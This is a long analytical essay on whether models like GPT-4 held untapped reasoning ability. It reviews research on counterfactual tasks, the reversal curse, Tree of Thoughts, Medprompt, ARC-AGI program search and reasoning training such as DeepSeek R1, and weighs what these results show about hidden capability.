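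In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text should do better when the task is common or the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if neither should matter. They tested the models on eleven tasks, including decoding simple ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

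GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was more likely. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger difference for counting letters. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters but only 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

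Bayes' rule offers an explanation:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second how common the answer is in general. Suppose GPT-4's rough count of the letters makes the correct answer, 29, twice as likely as 30, but 30 is five times as common in text. The combined odds are then 5 to 2 in favour of 30, so GPT-4 will usually get it wrong. A more precise count would outweigh the difference in how common the numbers are. On this account, GPT-4 does work on the problem, but imprecisely, and it falls back on familiar text for what it can't work out. Luck could hardly explain even the 13% score on unlikely messages, since a correct answer requires getting an entire string of unrelated words right.

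Wu and colleagues tested recall more directly. They took eleven tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each, so that the same kind of reasoning led to a different answer. One example is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 7 + 2 makes 10. To add 27 and 62, we write 0 and carry 1, then 2 + 6 + 1 makes 10 again, so the answer is 100 instead of the usual 89. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out without having memorised the sums in base 9.

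A model might also fail because it has not understood the changed rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easy check for each task, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. With a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check on the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 9) | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a Python program does (lists numbered from 1) | 74% | 25% | 91% |
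| Logic (premises that contradict common sense) | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Placing objects on a map (all directions reversed) | 98% | 9% | 100% |

GPT-4's score of 54% is hardly better than guessing, since half of the chess openings were legal. When it had to draw objects upside down, GPT-4 also lost much of the drawing ability that had impressed Bubeck and colleagues. Human judges recognised the intended object in 86% of its ordinary drawings but accepted only 51% of the upside-down ones.

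GPT-4 did better when the changed rule was itself fairly common. It scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. It still had some success on the changed tasks, and tended to do best on those where it also did best under the usual rules. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can occur together, in proportions that vary by task.

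### Facts that work in only one direction

GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs.

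Berglund and colleagues did not know what text GPT-4 had trained on, and its post-training might have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. So they also tested Llama-1 base models, which had no such post-training, and found the same pattern. In a more controlled experiment, they fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest version could give the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, models of every size tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, were no more likely to produce the correct name from the description than a random one.

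GPT-4 easily reversed facts that appeared in its prompt, so it could evidently make the inference, but training had stored facts in a form it could use in only one direction. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, though Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as extreme as the one in their experiment.

The training method seems to be responsible for the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which had a different training objective. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed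 questions.

The reversal curse supports the weak version of the argument, since different training fixed the failure and a larger network did not. It counts against the strong version for facts that appeared in only one order in GPT-4's training data. A prompt can't retrieve a link that training never formed, although a model might find the answer by recalling the mother of each celebrity on a list.

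### Reasoning, recall or luck

Some people think a single good answer proves that a model has an ability, because a network can't carry out a calculation that its weights don't support. Sceptics reply that the model may have recalled similar text or been lucky.

Luck is easy to rule out with enough attempts. On questions with five options, guessing gets about 20 out of 100 right and almost never gets 40. Recall is harder to rule out, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training data. Researchers can write new problems or change the rules of old ones, but they must make sure the changed version isn't hard for some unrelated reason.

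A dispute about analogies shows how difficult it can be to infer GPT-4's reasoning from its answers. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could solve many kinds of analogy. GPT-3 beat people on number puzzles the researchers had invented for the study. Two groups of critics then tried letter analogies with a shuffled alphabet. In an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n, for example, if "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "b f z t" should change to "b f z n", because the last letter moves one place forward. GPT-4 did much worse on these problems than with the normal alphabet, and the critics concluded that its earlier success had depended on similarity to its training data.

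In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that problems with a shuffled alphabet also require careful counting, which is difficult for language models. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to find each letter's position, and did about as well as people. Of its wrong answers, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in one of the critics' studies.

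This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the analogies, but it does not prove that counting was the only obstacle. The version without code had to answer immediately, with no explanation, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning. Webb and colleagues also asked the version with code again whenever it declined to answer. Whichever change helped most, the failure came from how people used the model, as the fourth premise requires.

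Much of GPT-4's trouble with base-9 addition went away when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 88%, which closed about four-fifths of the gap with base 10. In base 8 it reached 99.9%. GPT-4 could not have reached these scores by recalling memorised base-10 sums, because the same sum usually has a different answer in base 8 or 9. Wu and colleagues doubted that more examples would close the rest of the gap in base 9, since the gains were levelling off.

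The third premise is therefore only partly true. GPT-4 could follow a procedure on problems it was unlikely to have memorised, but its accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the task and the answer were. Its scores on familiar examinations probably overstated how well it would reason about something new. The fourth premise is true of several of the failures, some caused by prompting and others by training. But nobody outside OpenAI could test GPT-4 at several sizes, so these studies can't rule out that a larger network would have handled the unfamiliar versions better.

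### Later models on the same tests

OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, still showed these weaknesses, but less strongly. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on the preview version. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But it did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, scoring 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100% for first letters.

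Some of the remaining difference didn't show because the tasks had become too easy. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", the model was noticeably better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It also wrote far more reasoning for the unusual acronyms than for the ordinary ones, although it got nearly all of both right.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in DeepSeek-R1. The model correctly decoded a message of nonsense words, but repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because it made no sense in English. When encoding a message, it worked out the steps correctly and then gave the wrong final answer. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. Given 32 attempts, every model solved every base-10 addition problem, with numbers of up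 to ten digits. In multiplication, the models failed to solve an average of 40% of base-7 problems, a higher share than in base-10.

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. The tests do show that training a model to reason can make up for much of its dependence on familiar text, and that this dependence is easiest to see on problems near the limit of its ability.

### Random and systematic errors

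Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random and how much is systematic. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. For programming tasks, each automatic test of the model's code was scored 1 if the code passed and 0 if it failed. Two models that each pass half of all tests can have different kinds of error. If one passes each test half the time, its average score on each test is 0.5, so bias² and variance are both 0.25 and half of its error is random. If the other always passes the same half of the tests and fails the rest, it has no variance, so all of its error is systematic.

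The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. As they reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate on average, but a larger share of their error was random. Hägele and colleagues suggest that random variation builds up over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects it.

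In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the random share of those errors also fell. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. This suggests that increasing size reduced systematic errors on hard questions faster than random ones. If the same was true at GPT-4's size, a bigger network would have made fewer mistakes but would still have been unreliable on hard problems.

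Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones without changing the weights. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it, but the bias did not change. Averaging is much less useful for an agent acting in the world, because the agent often can't undo a bad step and try again.

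Whether an error is random or systematic does not settle whether the model failed to use an ability or was too small to have it. The reversal curse, for example, is systematic but comes from training rather than size. In the multiple-choice tests, some of the measured randomness reflects sensitivity to the prompt, because Hägele and colleagues changed the solved examples in it each time. A model that guesses blindly is also inconsistent, so random errors suggest a hidden ability only if the model is right more often than chance.

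## Better results from the same weights

If the strong version of the argument is true, GPT-4 should have been able to do far better without changes to its weights. Within two months of its release, researchers began testing this by varying the prompts, the number of attempts and how they chose among the attempts.

### Searching for 24

In the Game of 24, players add, subtract, multiply or divide to make 24 from four numbers, using each number exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. After seeing five solved examples, it succeeded 7.3% of the time when it answered at once and only 4.0% when it wrote out its steps. About 60% of the written attempts went wrong at the first step. GPT-4 writes from left to right, so once it has written "4 + 9" it usually continues from there,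 even if no solution starts that way.

The Tree of Thoughts method makes GPT-4 consider several steps before it commits to one:

1. GPT-4 proposes possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. A second prompt asks GPT-4 whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. It answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times for each proposal.
3. An ordinary program keeps the five most promising proposals and drops the rest.
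4. The process repeats for the second and third steps, and GPT-4 then writes out the full equation.

This raised GPT-4's success rate to 74%. Keeping only one proposal at each step gave 45%. Extra attempts alone would not have done as well, since when GPT-4 made 100 ordinary written attempts at each game, at least one was correct in only 49% of the games.

Model size may still matter for this method. *Tree of Thoughts* uses one model both to propose steps and to judge them, and *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) reports that larger models excel at proposing steps rather than judging them.

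### Medical exam questions

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden ability in medicine, which, unlike the Game of 24, requires a great deal of knowledge. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, they tested GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. With five fixed examples in its prompt, GPT-4 got 81.4% right.

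The Medprompt method first builds a pool of worked examples. GPT-4 explains and answers a set of practice questions, and a program keeps only the explanations that led to the known correct answer. For each exam question, the program then finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's own explanations. GPT-4 reasons through the exam question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program selects the most common answer. Shuffling the options helps because GPT-4 is slightly more likely to choose options in certain positions in the list.

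Medprompt raised the score to 90.2%, which cut the number of wrong answers nearly in half. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with special training in medicine, had scored 86.5%. Written reasoning contributed the most to the gain, 3.4 percentage points. When Nori and colleagues compared sets of examples without voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with explanations it had written itself and 83.8% with those that medical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2.

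Anyone who tries many prompts on the same questions may pick one that just happens to suit them. Nori and colleagues therefore set aside a fifth of each of their nine medical datasets until they had finished designing the method. The average score was 91.3% on these unseen questions and 90.6% on the others. The same method raised scores by an average of 7.3 points in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, about as much as in medicine.

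This is good evidence that GPT-4 had more medical knowledge than its ordinary answers showed. But its score started at 81.4%, so the additional knowledge was small compared with what those answers already showed. Nori and colleagues could not rule out that some of the questions were in GPT-4's training data, and they warned against treating exam scores as a measure of usefulness in a hospital.

### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

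The largest searches used GPT-4o on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to resist memorisation. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs a competition on the puzzles, puts GPT-4's score near zero and GPT-4o's at 5% in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

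In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a method that scores 50% on the ARC-AGI benchmark in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. GPT-4o receives each puzzle as an image and as text, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning. It reasons about the rule and writes a Python program to carry it out, about 5,000 times per puzzle. The method runs every program on the example grids. GPT-4o then receives the outputs of the 12 most promising programs and writes about 3,000 corrected versions. Finally, the method submits up to three guesses, choosing the most common answers from the programs that reproduce all the examples.

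Greenblatt's first prompt solved 25% of the puzzles with 1,024 programs each, and his best one solved 30%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. All the uncorrected programs together solved 37%, and corrections raised the total to 50%. He estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the first.

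He ran the method on only 100 test puzzles, so the standard error is about 5 points, and ARC Prize may have measured GPT-4o's 5% score on a different set. A later result has a more comparable baseline. According to ARC Prize, Jeremy Berman raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 14% to 53.6% on a single set of semi-private puzzles by having it generate many programs using a procedure modelled on evolution.

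Some of GPT-4o's failures had little to do with reasoning. It could not read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12 cells, and its programs were often off by one row or column. Greenblatt expected better vision to help considerably. But he also thought that GPT-4o reasoned poorly and that a smart person who saw only the text version of the puzzles could do much better by spending a long time on each.

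### Converting gains into training compute

Nine points on a medical exam and seventy on a number game are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model that took C operations to train scores p on a test, and a better prompt raises its score to p*. Let C′ be the number of training operations that a similar model would need to score p* without the better prompt. The compute-equivalent gain is

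C′ / C.

If written reasoning raises a model's score from 60% to 70%, and five times the training compute would have raised it as much, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from results in other papers. Often they could only find a lower limit, from a case where a model with the improvement beat a larger model without it. Their estimates for methods that leave the weights alone were:

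| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer, compared with normal use |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | more than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | more than 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | about 80 times |
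| Tree of Thoughts | not enough data | 100 times |

A gain in compute corresponds to a smaller gain in size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If developers increase both by the same factor, a chain of thought with a compute gain of 9 would be equivalent to training a network three times as large on three times as much text.

The exchange rate also applies only to the test used to measure it. More training compute usually helps with many tasks, while learning to use a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues point out that many of these methods work only in models above a certain size, and that a chain of thought typically helps larger models more. Size may therefore still matter when better prompting produces large gains, because a smaller model might not have had the ability that the prompt brought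 out.

### Answers that are likely as a whole

Nobody outside OpenAI could experiment freely with the GPT-4 base model. With open base models, researchers can compare reinforcement learning with better ways of using the same network's existing weights. Karan and Du (2025) made this comparison in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a sampling method that needs no extra training, data or answer key.

A model's probability for a whole answer, p(x), is the product of its probabilities for each token. Karan and Du's method aims to draw answers in proportion to p(x)^α, with α set to 4. If one answer is twice as likely as another, the method should draw it 16 (2⁴) times as often.

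Most language models already have a setting, called temperature, that favours likely tokens. But temperature works on one token at a time, which can give very different results from working on whole answers. Suppose a reply can open in two ways. Opening A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each, so the openings have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Raising those two probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives opening A a 16% chance. Doing the same to the probabilities of the four complete answers gives opening A an 84% chance, because it leads to the likeliest answer. Working with whole answers therefore helps a model avoid openings that are likely only because they lead to several less likely answers.

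The method works by improving a draft, because calculating the probability of every possible answer would be impossible. It picks a random point in the draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. It usually keeps the new version if it is likelier, and sometimes keeps a less likely one to avoid getting stuck. The exact rule also corrects for how likely the model was to propose each version. The draft grows in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rounds of rewriting per block, so the model generates about nine times as many tokens as usual.

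Karan and Du compared the method with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
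| Qwen2.5-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

The method came within 4 points of reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, though the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Most of the gain over the base model came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation. The base scores were low partly because the models sampled unlikely tokens too often.

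Still, these models could evidently solve many more problems than they ordinarily did. The final answers were only slightly longer, so extra written reasoning can't explain much of the gain. With many attempts per problem, the method solved about the same share of the mathematics problems as the base model. It seems to have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the models to solve new problems.

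### Two tokens at the start of a reply

An even smaller change can have a similar effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the best opening was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. Reinforcement learning had raised the same base model's score to 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%.

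Wang and colleagues found these openings without an answer key. They listed 20 openings that the model was already fairly likely to use, had it answer 30 practice problems 16 times with each, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. "Okay" lengthened Olmo's replies from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length was not the main reason for the gain. The opening still helped when they cut all replies off at the same length, and some other openings doubled the length while lowering the score.

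Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same openings, from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. After the first two tokens, the trained and base models made similar predictions when given the same text, so much of the training's effect was to improve how the model starts its replies.

The word "okay" has no special connection with mathematics. But late in Olmo's pretraining, its developers had included reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those passages began with "Okay". To check whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the text for that stage and trained the model on it again, from the same starting point. With "Chicken" as its opening, the model had previously scored 2.4%, because it tended to write about chickens. After the change it scored 37.2%, about as well as it did with "Okay". (Both scores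 are lower than the original 78% because this stage of training was only a tenth as long.)

In another version, Wang and colleagues also put "Okay" in front of questions in the training text. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its score fell to 0.2%. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step".

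Choosing any two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 33 bits, far too few to teach a model competition mathematics, so Olmo's ability must already have been in its weights. Olmo had this ability because its developers had trained it on thousands of model-written examples of careful reasoning, which supports the weak version of the argument as much as the strong one. GPT-4 came out before such examples were common in pretraining data, so it may have had much less of this ability to bring out. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest that differences in training data could explain this.

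### Recognising the answer

A model that sometimes finds the right answer is much more useful when its answers can be checked. When GPT-4 made 100 written attempts at each Game of 24, it found a solution to 49% of the games, but its most common answer was correct in only 9%. Anyone can check a solution to this game by doing the arithmetic, and in ARC-AGI a computer can run each program on the example grids. Business plans and legal arguments have no such check, so a correct answer among a hundred wrong ones is nearly useless.

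Tree of Thoughts partly avoided this problem by having GPT-4 judge its own steps, and Medprompt did so by taking a vote among its answers. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

### What the person contributes

Greenblatt spent six days writing examples, designing ways to show the grids as text and testing his prompts. A commenter objected that a person, not GPT-4o, had studied the puzzles, worked out a method and handed some of the work to GPT-4o. People also devised the strategy for the Game of 24, deciding to split each game into three equations and to drop hopeless steps early.

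The strong version of the argument allows for good prompts and working arrangements, so the results still count despite this help. But if people have to design a new method for every kind of task, the combined system depends on their intelligence as well as the model's. Medprompt is stronger evidence here because it worked in other subjects without changes and GPT-4 wrote its own explanations. It still needed practice questions with known answers, and all of its tests were multiple choice.

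### How far luck can go

Random guessing can solve some problems if given enough attempts. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) counts nearly 13,000 distinct expressions for any four numbers in the Game of 24. If ten of those equaled 24, a hundred random guesses would include a solution about 7% of the time. GPT-4's 49% is well above that, so its attempts were much better than random.

The ARC-AGI result is harder to judge. One reader of Greenblatt's post on Redwood Research's blog thought that writing 5,000 programs per puzzle was closer to luck than to reasoning, and wanted to see the method work with fewer than 500. Greenblatt argued that thousands of random Python programs would not solve the puzzles, so GPT-4o's programs must have been close to the right ones. He took this as evidence that the model learned something from the examples in each puzzle, though much less efficiently than people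 do.

ARC Prize says that brute-force search without any AI can solve at least half of the puzzles. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning, even if GPT-4o reached it in a more intelligent way. ARC Prize also estimated that beating the benchmark by sampling alone would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. GPT-4o may be able to write a correct program with its existing weights, but it makes little sense to call this a hidden ability when it succeeds so rarely.

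Failing to bring out an ability does not prove that a model lacks it, either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a model might do best with strategies very different from any that people would show it, so having it imitate human examples may not reveal its best performance.

### How much is left to bring out

In a 2025 debate on the internet forum LessWrong, Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argued that the models of the time had a lot of untapped ability. Like Jack Clark in 2023, he pointed to GPT-3, whose abilities were mostly unknown at its release. He expected the gap between models' known and actual abilities to be large because companies were now racing to build the next model before they understood the current one. He worried that safety rules based on what a model can visibly do would take effect too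 late.

Greenblatt, whose work on ARC-AGI had shown how much search could add, thought that the gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Developers were now using large amounts of reinforcement learning, which should be reasonably good at bringing out abilities on the tasks it covers. He acknowledged that models might still underperform on messier work where success is hard to check. He guessed that spending far more on computing each answer might give results that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later, but that this would be too expensive to be practical.

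Other participants disagreed about the value of better tools. One pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a bug-fixing test with only a command line and 74% with a more elaborate setup. Another had watched models struggle with unfamiliar code and thought they lacked intelligence rather than support. Anthropic, however, had let a model run a small shop and attributed many of its mistakes to a lack of tools and careful prompts. Alfour also argued that if people can't think of untapped uses today, that proves little, because in three years they will know much better what to do with these models.

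One participant proposed testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could perform at the current level if people did everything possible to bring out their abilities. The result could help settle the matter. If the strong version of the argument is true, an old model should be able to catch up on a wide range of work, not just on puzzles whose answers can be checked automatically.

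The compute-equivalent gain gives a rough idea of how hard that would be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger training runs and better algorithms are together equivalent to increasing pretraining compute more than tenfold each year. A year-old model would therefore need a gain of over 10 to catch up, and an 18-month-old model a gain of over 30, on top of any methods already used with the newer model. Davidson and colleagues found gains of that size on particular tests, but not in general. At the same rate, Greenblatt's 6 to 12 months would correspond to a gain of roughly 3 to 10. A fair test would also have to keep newer models from writing the old model's prompts or checking its answers, because some of the improvement would otherwise come from the newer models' weights.

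## Whether further training adds ability to the same base model

Better prompts and searches raised GPT-4's scores on particular tests, but they did not make it as capable as people across many kinds of work. Training that changes the weights might do more. If developers post-train the same base model in several ways, the versions share the same size and pretraining, so neither can explain differences in their performance.

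### GPT-4 on METR's agent tasks

METR made a comparison of this kind in 2024, in the study that produced the figures Aschenbrenner quoted. METR tested several versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and researching a science question online. At each step the model could reason or run a command, and it could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

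With almost the same basic software, the base model succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 version 30% of the time. METR gives the gain as 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then tried to improve the agent itself by adding tools for browsing and editing files and having GPT-4 propose eight actions at each step. Another copy of the model, which METR had trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose by 8 points to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

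OpenAI's training thus produced about three quarters of the total gain. METR may have overstated this share, since it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It also expected further work to bring substantial improvements. Still, the result is evidence against the view that GPT-4 lacked only good tools and prompts, because a skilled team supplied both and the agent still failed most of the tasks.

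Aschenbrenner gives 20% for the version OpenAI released in March 2023, so three more months of work seem to have added another 10 points. The first public GPT-4 therefore did less than its base model could support. That fits the weak version of the argument. It also fits the strong version if the extra training was light, but outsiders can't check that.

The gain that METR found does not appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The March version of GPT-4 scores 126 and the June version 122, but the margins of error overlap, so the June version may not be worse.

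### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The best-documented case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with its weights and a description of its training. R1 has the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released the month before. This base is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning alone. The base model made several attempts at each of a large number of problems that a computer could check, such as mathematics questions with known answers and programs with automatic tests. The training method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i receives the score rᵢ, its advantage is

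Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average score) / (the group's standard deviation).

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

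DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school pupils, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had shown it examples of long reasoning at this stage. But they were hard to read and often mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used a longer procedure:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning.
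2. It applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, programming, science and logic, with a small reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time to a wider range of requests. A computer checked the answers where it could, and a model of human preferences scored the rest.

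DeepSeek's own tests compare R1 with the ordinary version of V3:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

R1 improved on V3 most on problems where long reasoning helps, and much less on factual recall. The comparison probably understates what reasoning training can do, because V3's post-training already included some reasoning generated by an early R1-type model.

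DeepSeek later post-trained the same base model twice more. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. An update of V3 in March 2025 reached 137.1, and an update of R1 that May reached 142.0. The best score from this base model therefore rose by almost 9 points in five months without new pretraining. The March update lacked R1's separate reasoning stage, so longer reasoning can't account for the whole improvement.

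This is strong evidence for the weak version of the argument. A network that already did well after ordinary post-training did far better after a different kind, with no additional parameters. The evidence for the strong version is more mixed. The training was more than light tuning, since it used hundreds of thousands of examples and two long rounds of reinforcement learning. But a model descended from the same base wrote most of those examples, so much of their content came from the network itself. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that its pretraining text included web pages with many answers by OpenAI's models. As with Olmo and "Okay", some of the reasoning ability may have come from other models' writing, of which GPT-4 had seen much less.

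DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. After this training, the model scored only 47.0% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model to imitate R1's answers, it scored 72.6%, slightly more than R1-Zero. The smaller model therefore had enough capacity for the higher score, but reinforcement learning had not produced it. A larger or better pretrained model may gain more from reinforcement learning even when a smaller one has the capacity for the same skill.

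### Models thought to share GPT-4o's base

OpenAI may have done something similar over a longer period. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 128.8, o1 scores 142.7, o3 scores 147.1 and GPT-5.1 (November 2025) scores 149.6. OpenAI has not confirmed that all four models have the same base, but if they do, later training and longer reasoning added about 21 points.

The evidence is strongest for o1. The newsletter article *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* says that o1 comes from GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* more cautiously calls GPT-4o o1's "likely predecessor", and attributes o1's advantage to training on reasoning rather than much more training compute.

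The main evidence that o3 shares a base model with GPT-4o and o1 is that their pretraining losses are almost equal. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses between about 0.902 and 0.904 for all three. A shared base would explain this, but separately trained networks can also reach the same loss.

The evidence for GPT-5.1 is weaker, and outside analysts disagree about it. Some think it came from GPT-4o's base. Others object that GPT-4o works directly with images and sound in a way that GPT-5 does not, and suggest that GPT-4.1 is more closely related. One analyst who tested the models on obscure facts suspects that OpenAI added newer text to an old base or to its training data. If so, GPT-5.1 does not show what post-training alone can do, because its pretraining also changed.

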